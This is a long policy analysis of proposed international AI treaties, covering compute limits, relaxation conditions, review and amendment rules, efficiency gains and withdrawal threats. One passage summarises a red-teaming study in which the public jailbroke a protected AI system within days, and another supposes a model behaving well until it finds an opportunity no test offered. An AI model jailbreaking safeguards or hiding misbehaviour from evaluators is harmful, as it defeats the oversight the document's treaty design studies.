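Suppose an AI agreement caps training runs for 60 months and a large data centre takes 12 months to build, the longer of Finke's two building times. A company that expects the agreement to lapse will want the building ready on the first day of month 61. It should therefore start construction at the end of month 48. If T is the length of the term and B the building time, preparation pays from

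T − B = 60 − 12 = 48 months.

With the shorter time of four months, the company could wait until month 56. It might also secure land and an electricity connection years earlier, since these cost much less than chips.

A compute limit alone does not forbid any of this. The company breaks no rule until it starts a training run above the ceiling, and it can tell inspectors, perhaps truthfully, that it needs the new data centre to run existing AI services. Once one company starts to build, its competitors and their governments have to consider doing the same.

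Shorter terms make the problem worse. With a 12-month build, the preparation period takes up 5 per cent of a twenty-year term, 20 per cent of a five-year term and half of Finke's two-year extension. If the parties kept renewing for two years at a time, companies would spend every second year deciding whether to prepare for expiry.

Uncertainty about renewal discourages some of this building, but perhaps not much. Let p be the chance that the parties renew, G the gain from being ready if they do not, and L the loss on the building if they do. Early construction pays if

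(1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G / (G + L).

Suppose a company that builds a data centre early would gain $10 billion if the limits expire and lose $2 billion if they are renewed. It should build unless it thinks renewal is more than 83 per cent likely. If it can rent out most of the data centre for permitted work, the loss might fall to $0.5 billion, and it should build unless it thinks renewal is more than 95 per cent likely. These sums are invented, but whatever the gain, a smaller loss makes building early worthwhile at a higher chance of renewal. Data centres have other uses, so a company risks little by building early.

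The chance of renewal also depends on what companies do. A company with a finished data centre has a strong reason to lobby against renewal, and Finke warns that the end date would give such groups a point on which to focus their lobbying. Renewal is easy if everyone expects it, because few companies build, but widespread doubt leads to construction, a larger lobby and growing distrust between governments, which may prevent renewal.

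Finke notes that the parties might have to widen the limits to cover preparation, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to track chip and specialized memory orders, new power connections and the construction of large sites, and compare them with demand for permitted services. They would also have to monitor small experiments that help a company plan a much larger run. MIRI's drafts already include chip tracking and research restrictions, but they let members keep making and using chips under supervision.

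The parties could forbid new data centres in the final year, but this would hurt ordinary users of AI and might only move the construction to an earlier year. A narrower rule would require new sites to connect their chips with slow cables until the parties settled whether to renew. Scher and colleagues note that with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links between chips than running a finished model does. A company would therefore have to rewire its data centre after the expiry before it could train there. That would reduce its head start without closing its business, though new training methods could make the rule useless.

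An earlier vote would also help. If the parties voted in month 36, a company that needed 12 months to build would know the result before it had to start. It would have no reason to prepare yet if they renewed the agreement, but if they voted against renewal, everyone would have two years to get ready for a race. An early vote would therefore remove the uncertainty without preventing a race. The parties could make winning the race less valuable by raising the ceiling in steps. Finke wants gradual increases once the parties have accepted relaxation conditions, but if they accept none and the agreement lapses, the whole limit disappears at once.

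### Finke's four tests

The problem with a fixed end date is that it isn't tied to the danger, as a relaxation condition is supposed to be. Finke judges possible conditions by four tests.

Accuracy means the condition is met only when the parties have dealt adequately with the risk. The condition has to remain accurate even when companies try to meet its wording but not its purpose, and when opponents of AI try to keep the agreement in force after it has become unnecessary. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether the condition has been met, using evidence that all the parties trust. Preservation of sovereignty means a government has a plausible way out if it changes its mind about the risks and benefits. Precedent means similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

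| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
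| Conditions written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both technical safety research and society's ability to cope with effects of AI such as cyberattacks or mass unemployment. An agreement with no end condition gets a medium rating for accuracy because it would end only if all parties consented, which they presumably would not do while the danger remained.

Finke does not add up the ratings, but a rough sum helps to explain the recommendation. If high counts as 3, medium as 2 and low as 1, and all four tests matter equally, the fixed time limit comes first with 9 points, ahead of preparedness with 8. Finke, however, ranks accuracy as the most important test, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, preparedness leads with 23 points, followed by the absence of incidents with 21 and the fixed time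 limit with 19. The choice between a date and a safety condition therefore depends largely on how much governments care about accuracy.

Finke's ranking rests on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. Less frightened governments would probably care more about keeping their freedom and having familiar, easily checked rules, so they would prefer a fixed end date. Some of the ratings are also debatable. For example, the high rating of fixed terms for precedent fits the NPT well, but New START and the naval treaty both ended without an adequate replacement.

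The more directly a condition addresses the danger, the harder it is to verify. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an article supporting the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues also propose, suggests allowing a model if its developer can demonstrate that the risk of losing control of it is below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure taken from the safety standard for nuclear reactors. This limit looks precise and addresses the right danger, but confirming it with 95 per cent confidence by counting failures would require about 150,000 years of operation without a single one. A million copies of a model could reach that total in two months, but they would share the same faults and so would not count as separate trials. A model might also behave well until it has an opportunity that no test offered.

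Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable account of how a model works inside. Britain's AI safety institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, says that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe. They also report Righetti's point that a model that cannot do the tasks in a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that can do them is not necessarily dangerous. Such tests could therefore justify keeping a limit on models that are not dangerous, and they help least with the powerful models that a relaxation would allow.

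### How conditions can be gamed or blocked

The parties could appoint a council of experts and relax the limit when the council approves. Finke considers asking the council to estimate the chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. The limit would end if keeping it no longer reduced the danger, or if ending it reduced the danger more.

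Governments that wanted a particular answer could appoint experts who already held it. If a council of twenty had to be unanimous to lift the limit, one such member could keep it forever, while under a simple majority rule eleven could lift it. Companies could also influence the result through research grants and, because they own the most capable models, through control of the evidence. Finke worries instead that even an honest council might be more cautious than the governments it served, or weigh unemployment against extinction differently, and that governments that foresaw this might refuse to join.

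A list of technical problems would leave the council less discretion. Finke compares such a list to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a prize for each solution. The parties might require a mathematical proof that a class of useful AI systems cannot cause certain harms, or a model whose every output researchers can explain. Many developers think such proofs are out of reach. If they are right, requiring one would amount to a permanent ban, but a condition that developers can meet may be too weak.

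Whether an AI system passes can depend on which test a treaty requires, as one set of experiments that Finke describes shows. Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic offered testers rewards for finding an input that would make a protected AI system give harmful answers to all ten of a set of forbidden questions. After 3,000 hours of work, none had succeeded. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people beat it within five days. The system would have passed under a treaty that required 3,000 hours of testing but failed under one that required a week of public attack. A government that wanted a higher limit would argue for the easier test.

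A count of AI incidents could be manipulated, although it looks more objective. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them (57 per cent) to malicious actors. The parties would have to choose a number low enough to count as safe. Anyone who wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose, and a criminal gang could keep the limits in force without meaning to. Companies that wanted the limits to end could fail to report incidents or blame the user instead of the system. Finke admits that it may be unclear whether an incident is attributable to the AI, which is hard to reconcile with a high rating for verifiability.

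The bigger problem is that a year without incidents under the limits reveals little about what would happen if the limits were lifted. Any incidents would come from systems the agreement already allows. Their absence would be weak evidence that companies handle those systems well, and almost no evidence about a system far above the limits.

The same difficulty affects MIRI's condition that alignment researchers build a record of success. If the agreement works, they will build that record on models below the ceiling, and they may not know whether their methods still work on much more capable ones. If the parties permit larger experiments to find out, they take some of the risk the agreement exists to avoid. Scher and colleagues would accept a long wait for this reason. An impatient government could object that researchers can never produce the required evidence.

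A joint global AI project is easy to verify, because the parties can see whether it exists, but it is also easy to block. If the condition requires the United States and China to take part, either can keep the limits in force by staying out or by rejecting every proposed site, budget and director. Finke adds that governments may not want to create a project that could become more powerful than any one of them. Governments eager to end the limits could set up a project in name only, with a small office and no control over the companies. MIRI's condition partly guards against this by requiring the project to proceed "with due caution", but someone would have to judge whether it did.

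Under Miotti and Wasil's Article VI, the same agency researches powerful AI and decides whether it can build such AI safely. Its staff might want to lift the ban so they can build the system they have been studying. Or they might fear being blamed for a disaster, and so never find the evidence compelling enough. An outside panel could review the evidence, but the draft does not provide for one.

### Why Finke leaves the conditions for later

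Since every condition on the list has a serious weakness, Finke does not choose among them. The body created during the first five years would write the conditions, drawing on several more years of research and experience with the limit. Finke expects that American and Chinese experts would give contradictory answers if surveyed today, but thinks their views will converge as the risks become clearer.

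Finke's proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Its signatories were not yet certain enough to restrict particular chemicals, so they promised to cooperate on research. Two years later they agreed on binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses this order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned. The restrictions would apply from the first day, and the parties would postpone only the decision about how to relax them.

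Under Finke's plan, this reversal gives a government that dislikes the restrictions an incentive to reject every set of conditions until the five years run out and the restrictions end. In 1985, such a government could delay restrictions by refusing to sign a protocol. The new body cannot prevent this because it can propose conditions but not accept them. Finke leaves acceptance to the parties so that they can reject conditions that are too lax or too strict. Even if a smaller group can decide for everyone, the United States and China could each block acceptance until the five years end if both are in that group.

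The parties could remove that temptation by keeping the existing limit in force until they accept a set of conditions. A government that wanted higher limits would then have to negotiate seriously about how to make them safe. But it would also be accepting a limit that might never end. Many governments refused to do that for the NPT in 1968, and agreed only after 25 years of experience with the treaty, five times as long as Finke's first term.

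## Review conferences and the updating of limits

A limit on training computation that stays in force until the parties change it avoids a rush to prepare for an end date. But developers keep finding ways to train better systems with the same amount of computation, so the limit gets weaker every year unless the parties revise it. Treaties usually leave revision to a review conference, which often has little power to change anything.

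The parties at a review conference usually try to agree on a document with recommendations for the next few years. This document is normally a political commitment and is not legally binding. It can still influence how lawyers read the treaty, because under the Vienna Convention anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning.

MIRI's drafts define a training run as computation that optimizes a model's parameters, which does not clearly include the computation a company uses to generate training data for a new model with an existing one. A conference could agree that this computation counts towards the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23, however, would change the text, so the parties would have to follow the amendment rule.

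Amendment rules are usually strict. Under the NPT, a majority of all parties must approve an amendment, including every recognized nuclear-weapon state and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors. An approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Scher and colleagues point out that the parties have never amended the NPT and have relied on its review conferences to adapt it.

### What the AI drafts provide

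Miotti and Wasil's draft provides for a yearly conference, the most frequent in any of the drafts, to review the 10^24 ceiling. But the draft has no voting rule or amendment article, and it gives the power to adjust the ceiling to the planned agency. Until that agency exists, the conference would probably need the consent of every state that a new ceiling would bind, since under the Vienna Convention an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it.

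The version of MIRI's draft agreement on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website requires a review conference every three years. A third of the parties must support a proposed amendment before the rest formally consider it, and it fails if any party votes against it. If the executive council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. The parties also meet at least once a year to set policy, adopt the budget, elect council members and revise the annexes.

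The 90-day rule resembles one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention, if a party objects to a technical change in the annexes, the proposal goes to the conference of the parties, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority. The parties made such a change after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. They agreed by consensus in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to the list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

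MIRI's revised version keeps the conference every three years but gives most members less say. The executive council convenes it and invites the other parties. Amendments take effect once the council agrees on them, and the council does not have to adopt anyone else's recommendations. If the United States and China decided to restrict running large models as well as training them, the change would apply to every other member, including those that objected. Scher and colleagues add that three years may be too long between conferences in a field that changes so quickly.

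The Conditional AI Safety Treaty relies on AI safety institutes, instead of a review conference, to revise its thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU AI Act similarly lets the EU's AI Office revise the Act's threshold. They also cite Heim and Koessler, who argue for revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months". Institutes could probably act that fast, but the proposal does not explain what happens if two of them want different thresholds.

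The Council of Europe's convention sets no fixed interval between conferences of its parties. In the text published by the European Commission, the Secretary General calls a conference "whenever necessary", or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks for one. Within two years of joining, each party must report on what it has done. The conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, but the Committee of Ministers must approve any amendment, and every party must then accept it. This may be adequate because the convention has no numerical limits that could go out of date.

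| Text | Regular review | Rule for amending the articles | Who can change the compute limit between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | Every year | None stated | The planned agency |
| Website version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Every three years | Any party can block | The agency's head for 30 days, then a council majority |
| Revised version, Scher and colleagues | Every three years | Consensus of the council | The agency's head for 30 days, then the council, where each member has a veto |
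| Scholefield and colleagues | None | None stated | AI safety institutes |
| Council of Europe convention | No fixed interval | Every party must accept | No compute limit |

### What the NPT's reviews have achieved

The NPT's parties have met roughly every five years since 1975 to review the treaty. They try to adopt a final document by consensus. Their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote once delegates have exhausted every effort to agree, but the parties have avoided voting on final documents.

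In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament. These included an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals, as well as preserving and strengthening the ABM Treaty. The United States left that treaty two years later, which shows that a consensus document can do little to bind a government that has changed its mind.

The 2005 conference spent more than half of its four weeks on its agenda and other procedure. The United States wanted to concentrate on Iran and North Korea and did not want to reaffirm the promises of 2000. Egypt and other non-aligned states insisted on those promises, and Iran resisted criticism of its own programme. The conference ended without agreement on substance.

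The 2010 conference did better, adopting a plan of 64 actions and calling for a meeting in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That meeting never took place. At the next review, in 2015, the United States blocked consensus over a new proposal for such a meeting, according to Arms Control Today. In 2022, Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

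The 2026 conference also failed, after four weeks. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus on an eight-page draft, and he did not put it forward for adoption. Several passages were disputed, but a major obstacle was the line "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran refused to accept this, and also objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

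Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. This is sensible, but when decisions require consensus, any government can insist on the issue it cares about most. An AI review could fail in the same way over Taiwan or trade, even if every party agreed about the compute limit.

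Viet called a third failed review "disastrous" for the NPT. The failure may have damaged the treaty's standing, but it did not change states' legal obligations, and no state has given notice of withdrawal since 2003. The NPT can survive failed reviews partly because its central rule, a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, forbids much the same thing in 2026 as it did in 1970. A fixed 10^24 FLOP limit on training restricts AI capabilities less each year, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same compute.

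### How fast a fixed limit loosens

If training efficiency doubles every m months, a limit that stays the same for t months will permit

2^(t/m)

times as much effective training as it did at the start. Effective training here means the computation that a developer would have needed to get the same result with the original methods.

The standard estimate of m comes from Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* rounds it to eight months. At that rate, a fixed limit would loosen by a factor of 2.8 in one year and 23 in three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) gives the estimate as 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At 8.4 months, the factors are about 2.7 and 20.

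Algorithmic progress may have become much faster since 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the least computation any model had needed to reach a given level of ability fell. Across several levels, the median decline was a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most gave a factor of about 60 a year.

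| Estimate | Months for efficiency to double | Loosening in one year | Loosening in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of the interval | 14.3 | 1.8 times | 6 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 8.4 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of the interval | 4.5 | 6.3 times | 256 times |
| MIRI, median | 2.9 | 16 times | About 4,100 times |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2 | 60 times | About 216,000 times |

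The last two rows are less reliable because they extend a trend from a short period over three years and rely on an average with subjective weights. The author's forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. The two methods also differ in scope, since Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, while the MIRI analysis includes later stages. Some of the recent gain may come from training small models on the output of larger ones, and gains from this source would slow if nobody built larger models.

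Even the slower estimates may exaggerate progress under a limit, because they come from years in which developers were also using far more computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past progress to the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer used in today's language models. This switch helps large training runs much more than small ones. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarizes that work, reports that the switch and a better balance between model size and training data account for 91 per cent of the gain at the largest scale. Small models have improved far less than earlier studies implied.

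If future improvements also depend on scale, a ceiling would stop developers from using many of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which abilities eventually stagnate once developers stop adding computation. But it suggests that a lasting limit might lead researchers to look for methods that suit small runs, as many academic laboratories already do.

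There is also evidence that progress has been fastest at modest levels of ability. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the computation needed to reach such levels fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, partly because some developers had better methods than others. These results are relevant to a 10^24 ceiling because it lies well below the frontier. The studies do not establish how fast a fixed limit would loosen, but drafters could not safely assume that it would remain as strict without revision.

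MIRI's drafts, unlike Miotti and Wasil's, restrict research into more efficient training to slow the loosening. If the restrictions doubled m to 16.8 months, a fixed limit would loosen by a factor of about 4 in three years instead of 20. Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue anyway. Progress could also jump suddenly, even a month after a review conference. Scher and colleagues worry about such jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

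The faster efficiency improves, the sooner a developer could match existing models without exceeding the ceiling. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. A run at the 10^24 ceiling could match them once efficiency had improved a hundredfold. That would take more than four and a half years if efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, but 19 months at MIRI's median rate.

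*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that efficiency gains also make it possible to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, so the parties would have to lower the permitted size of these clusters along with the ceiling. After three years in which efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, the largest cluster that MIRI's drafts leave unmonitored could do the equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 75 days instead of four years.

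The formula also gives the longest safe gap between revisions. If the parties will tolerate a k-fold loosening, they must revise the limit at least every

m × log₂(k) months.

An unchanged limit becomes twice as loose in 8.4 months on the standard estimate, or 2.9 months at MIRI's median rate. The yearly conference proposed by Miotti and Wasil is a little too slow for the standard estimate and much too slow for MIRI's. A conference every three years is too slow for either, so MIRI's drafts let the agency act between conferences.

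### How the ozone treaty updates its limits

The Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten its limits on ozone-destroying chemicals without ratifying a new text. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The parties meet every year and can use these assessments to adjust the limits on chemicals that the treaty already controls.

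The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority of the parties voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an ordinary amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

The Montreal Protocol's procedure for adjusting limits worked quickly by the standards of treaties. In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. They have made all their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote if consensus failed may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, although its effect is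 hard to separate from that of strong scientific evidence and the arrival of substitutes.

An AI agreement could let a similar majority change the number in its compute limit, while new kinds of restriction would still require an amendment. Expert panels would estimate how fast efficiency was improving, and governments would decide how to respond. This would be better than MIRI's three-yearly conference, where one party can block an amendment. However, the ozone timetable would need to be shortened. A party must circulate a proposed adjustment six months before the meeting, and the change normally takes effect about six months after the parties receive formal notice. Over those twelve months, efficiency gains would loosen a fixed compute limit by a factor of 2.7 on the standard estimate.

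Governments might also find a binding vote harder to accept for AI than for chemicals. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, but the closest substitute for computation is a more efficient training method, which MIRI's drafts would often forbid. And if a majority outvoted the United States or China, that country might choose to leave the agreement.

### Changing the limit between conferences

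In both of MIRI's drafts, the agency proposes changes to thresholds and technical definitions, drawing on tests of models trained within the limits. If waiting would create a security risk, its director-general can make immediate thirty-day changes to the compute ceiling, the size of clusters that require monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. This power would be useful after a sudden discovery like the transformer, when even a yearly conference would come too late.

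In the website version, an emergency change can last beyond thirty days only if the executive council approves it. Members have 24 hours to seek consensus before a majority can decide. Under the revised version, the United States and China can each refuse approval, which ends the change. A general rule in that version also lets either country veto the agency's decisions, but it is unclear whether this veto could cancel an emergency change before the thirty days are over.

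Neither version explicitly restricts the director-general's emergency power to tightening limits, though the requirement of a security risk suggests this restriction. Neither version forbids the director-general to reissue an order when it expires, so a director-general could try to keep a rejected limit in force by renewing it every month. Drafters could prevent this by requiring new evidence for a repeat order.

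Miotti and Wasil would let their proposed agency adjust both of the treaty's thresholds without requiring the parties' approval. That could be the fastest arrangement, but it has the fewest checks, unless the parties added some when they negotiated the agency's charter.

Faster updating gives an agency more discretion, and the uncertainty about m makes that discretion very large. Suppose the agency has left the ceiling at 10^24 for three years and wants to restore its original strictness. It should lower the ceiling to about 1.7 × 10^23 at the slow end of the standard estimate's confidence interval, but to about 4 × 10^21 at the fast end, which is less than the training MIRI's drafts now allow without any report. An official could defend either number with published research, and a government that disliked the choice could cite the same research against it.

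The parties could reduce this discretion by writing a schedule into the treaty. The ceiling might fall by 63 per cent each year, which would offset a 2.7-fold annual gain in efficiency. The agency could depart from the schedule only within a set range. The limit would then keep tightening even if a review conference failed. If efficiency improved more slowly than expected, however, the schedule would forbid harmless work, and a government that benefited from the stricter limit could refuse to agree to a correction.

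### Reviewing the agency itself

None of the AI drafts specifically requires a review of the agency's own conduct. In MIRI's website version, the article titled "ISIA Reviews" covers tests that the agency, the ISIA, performs on AI models, not the agency's own conduct. The three-yearly conference must review "the operation of this Treaty", which is broad enough to include the agency, but the agency does not have to explain its past decisions to the conference, and the conference does not have to judge them.

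The website version provides some ordinary supervision of the agency. The council oversees the agency's staff and can remove the director-general by a two-thirds vote, and the yearly meeting of all parties controls the budget. A party can appeal if the agency takes too long to approve a training run. The disputes article lets a party raise concerns about how the treaty is working, but the penalties it lists apply to governments that break the rules. A government that thought the agency had set an unreasonable ceiling would have to persuade the council or find enough allies to cut the budget.

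Small members have fewer options under the revised version, which drops the yearly meeting of all parties. The United States and China supervise the agency and convene the review conference, so a small country would have to take any complaint to the governments that control the agency. Both governments must consent to removing the director-general, so either could keep in office an official the other no longer trusted.

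For a review conference to assess the agency's conduct, the agency would have to publish each change to a limit, the evidence for it and whether later tests supported the change. Someone outside the agency would also have to examine its confidential records, including those on rejected training runs and leaks of companies' secrets, because most governments could not check these records themselves. Under MIRI's timetable, a director-general's four-year term would include only one or two review conferences, so the outside examiner would have to report more often than the conferences meet.

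## Whether the threat of leaving restrains an agency

A government that cannot change the agency's rules by voting or complaining can still threaten to leave. Supporters of an easy exit hope this threat will restrain the agency's officials.

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the general theory in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are unhappy with an organization can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). For a government, voice means arguing, voting, making private deals and withholding money. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, since officials have more reason to answer a complaint from a member they might lose.

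Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway gave poor service even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about service had switched to lorries, so the railway no longer heard from its harshest critics. Public money covered the income it lost.

The threat of leaving has restrained the International Whaling Commission at some times and not at others. In 1959 several whaling countries threatened to leave over their quotas. Britain and Japan stayed after the commission adjusted its policies, while the Netherlands left and came back three years later. In 1982 the commission agreed to stop commercial whaling. By then most members no longer hunted whales, so they lost little when a whaling country left. Japan announced its exit in 2018, after many failed attempts to negotiate, and the ban is still in force. The commission also lost one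 of the members that had voted most persistently to lift the ban.

### When a threat works

A threat to leave works only if the agency needs something the member provides and believes the member will leave. The member also must not be so much worse off outside that its threat looks like a bluff.

The United States met all these conditions at the Universal Postal Union, the UN body that sets what national postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. In 2018 it gave a year's notice of withdrawal, complaining that it was paid too little to deliver small parcels from China. Outside the union it could have set its own charges, and the other members did not want to lose reliable delivery to American addresses. They agreed to better terms, and the United States cancelled its notice before the year was up.

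A government can weaken its threats to leave by making too many of them, and it gains nothing by threatening to leave if nobody would mind. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, interviewed in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2026), point out that states would not bargain by threatening to leave unless leaving had drawbacks for both sides.

How much an organization needs a member depends on what the organization does. The International Bauxite Association, formed by countries that mine the ore for aluminium, could not function without Australia, which produced 30 per cent of the world's supply. Australia announced in 1991 that it would leave, and the association later dissolved. An AI agency would similarly depend on the countries that hold or make most AI chips.

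A country that leaves an international organization is usually worse off, but not disastrously so. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025) reports that after a country leaves, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it, other states sign fewer treaties with it, and it is less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A government with a serious grievance might accept these consequences.

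If one small member wins an exemption by threatening to leave, the others learn that they can do the same. An agency may therefore refuse a small country's reasonable request because it could not grant the same exemption to everyone.

### What the record shows

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, count 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They collected the cases mainly from news reports and checked them against archives and other sources. Their data cover 534 organizations, each with a founding treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. In *Good to know exiting an international organization*, a 2026 explainer for Good Authority, they report that only 90 of these organizations ever lost a member by withdrawal. They judge that about two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate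 change.

Governments do not carry out most threats to leave. The 2026 policy brief puts the share not carried out at about 90 per cent, while Vabulas put it at 80 per cent in an interview with Khan, *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) studied only regional organizations, such as the European Union, and found more than 120 threats and more than 50 exits since 1945. If most of those exits followed a threat, governments carried out a much larger share of their threats than the other two figures suggest. The figures probably differ because researchers have to decide whether a politician's angry remark counts as a threat.

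None of these figures measures how often threats succeed, since a government may drop its threat because it got what it wanted, because it was bluffing, or because it lost an election. The United States gave notice to the World Health Organization (WHO) in 2020, and President Biden cancelled it in January 2021 without waiting for any reform. A count of unfulfilled threats does not distinguish that case from the American success at the postal union.

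Even when change follows a threat to leave, other causes may explain it. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, its members moved faster towards spending 2 per cent of national income on defence. But they had set that target in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, and had other reasons to meet it. Good Authority adds that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform.

International organizations usually survive withdrawals, which weakens one reason their staff might give way to a threat to leave, the fear of collapse. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, compared how long 532 organizations lasted with and without withdrawals between 1909 and 2014, allowing for differences such as size, region and purpose. On average, a withdrawal made no clear difference. When a founding member announced that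 it was leaving, the risk that the organization would end in the following year was about five times as high. That result is fragile, because it is no longer statistically significant when measured from the date the exit takes effect.

Economically powerful members had left 51 of these organizations, and only five of them ceased to exist. The United States left twelve organizations between 1919 and 2011. All twelve survived, and it later rejoined six.

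This is weaker reassurance for an AI agency than it seems. An organization counts as alive in these data if it keeps a secretariat, has at least three members and meets at least once every ten years. The League of Nations met that test until 1946, although by then its membership had fallen from 58 countries to 23 and it had failed to prevent a world war. An AI agency could keep its offices open after the United States left and still have no control over the most advanced AI training. Its officials would have good reason to take an American threat to leave seriously even if their jobs were safe.

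Changes that follow a threat to leave can also go against the state that made it. Panke and colleagues found in their case studies that the regional organizations were often stronger afterward. A government that threatened to leave because an agency had too much power would not want the remaining members to give the agency more.

### The American departures of 2026

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. He had complained about the WHO's handling of Covid-19, its lack of reform and independence, and the size of American payments compared with China's. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and raised its members' compulsory fees. These steps addressed the loss of American money more than Trump's complaints.

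In May 2025 the remaining members also adopted an agreement on preparing for pandemics, which the Trump administration opposed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the members might not have reached it if the United States had still been taking part. This is possible, although negotiators had done most of the work before the Americans stopped participating. Either way, the departure did not move the WHO towards American policy on pandemics. Vabulas told Khan that the organization might still reform, but probably because of serious problems it already had, and that the exit was doing a lot of damage.

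On 7 January 2026 Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 more international bodies. IDDRI's *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations* traces the process back to February 2025, when he ordered a review of every intergovernmental organization the country belonged to. The list is less sweeping than it looks, because only six of the bodies are formal organizations by the researchers' definition, among them the International Tropical Timber Organization and a study group on lead and zinc. About half are UN bodies, and some of those, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States could not formally leave them.

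Even six departures would be a sharp break with the past, since the United States had previously left 18 organizations and never more than two in a year. But the list is a poor test of whether threats to leave restrain an agency, because Trump did not first offer most of these bodies terms on which the United States would stay, and several have little that the United States needs.

The main reform that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas connect with the American exits is UN80, a UN programme to cut costs and duplication. They think late payments and threats of withdrawal helped bring it about. UN80 began in March 2025, ten months before the list, so the list cannot have started it. Unpaid American dues had already left the UN short of money, and a member can withhold dues without leaving.

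The United States announced in 1983 that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, complaining among other things about uncontrolled spending. UNESCO cut its budget and changed how it hired staff, and the United States returned in 2003, partly to win support for the Iraq war. It left again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly because China was gaining influence in its absence. A third departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. The first departure probably helped to change UNESCO, but a two-decade absence would be a very slow check on an agency that regulates AI.

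### Who could threaten an AI agency

The United States and China would have the most leverage because they have most of the leading AI companies and would fund much of the agency's budget. MIRI's website draft bases each member's contribution on the scale for the UN budget, under which the United States pays 22 per cent and China about 20 per cent. The UN's industrial development agency, UNIDO, lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, and it cut staff and reorganized. Britain and Germany stayed because of those reforms, but the United States did not return.

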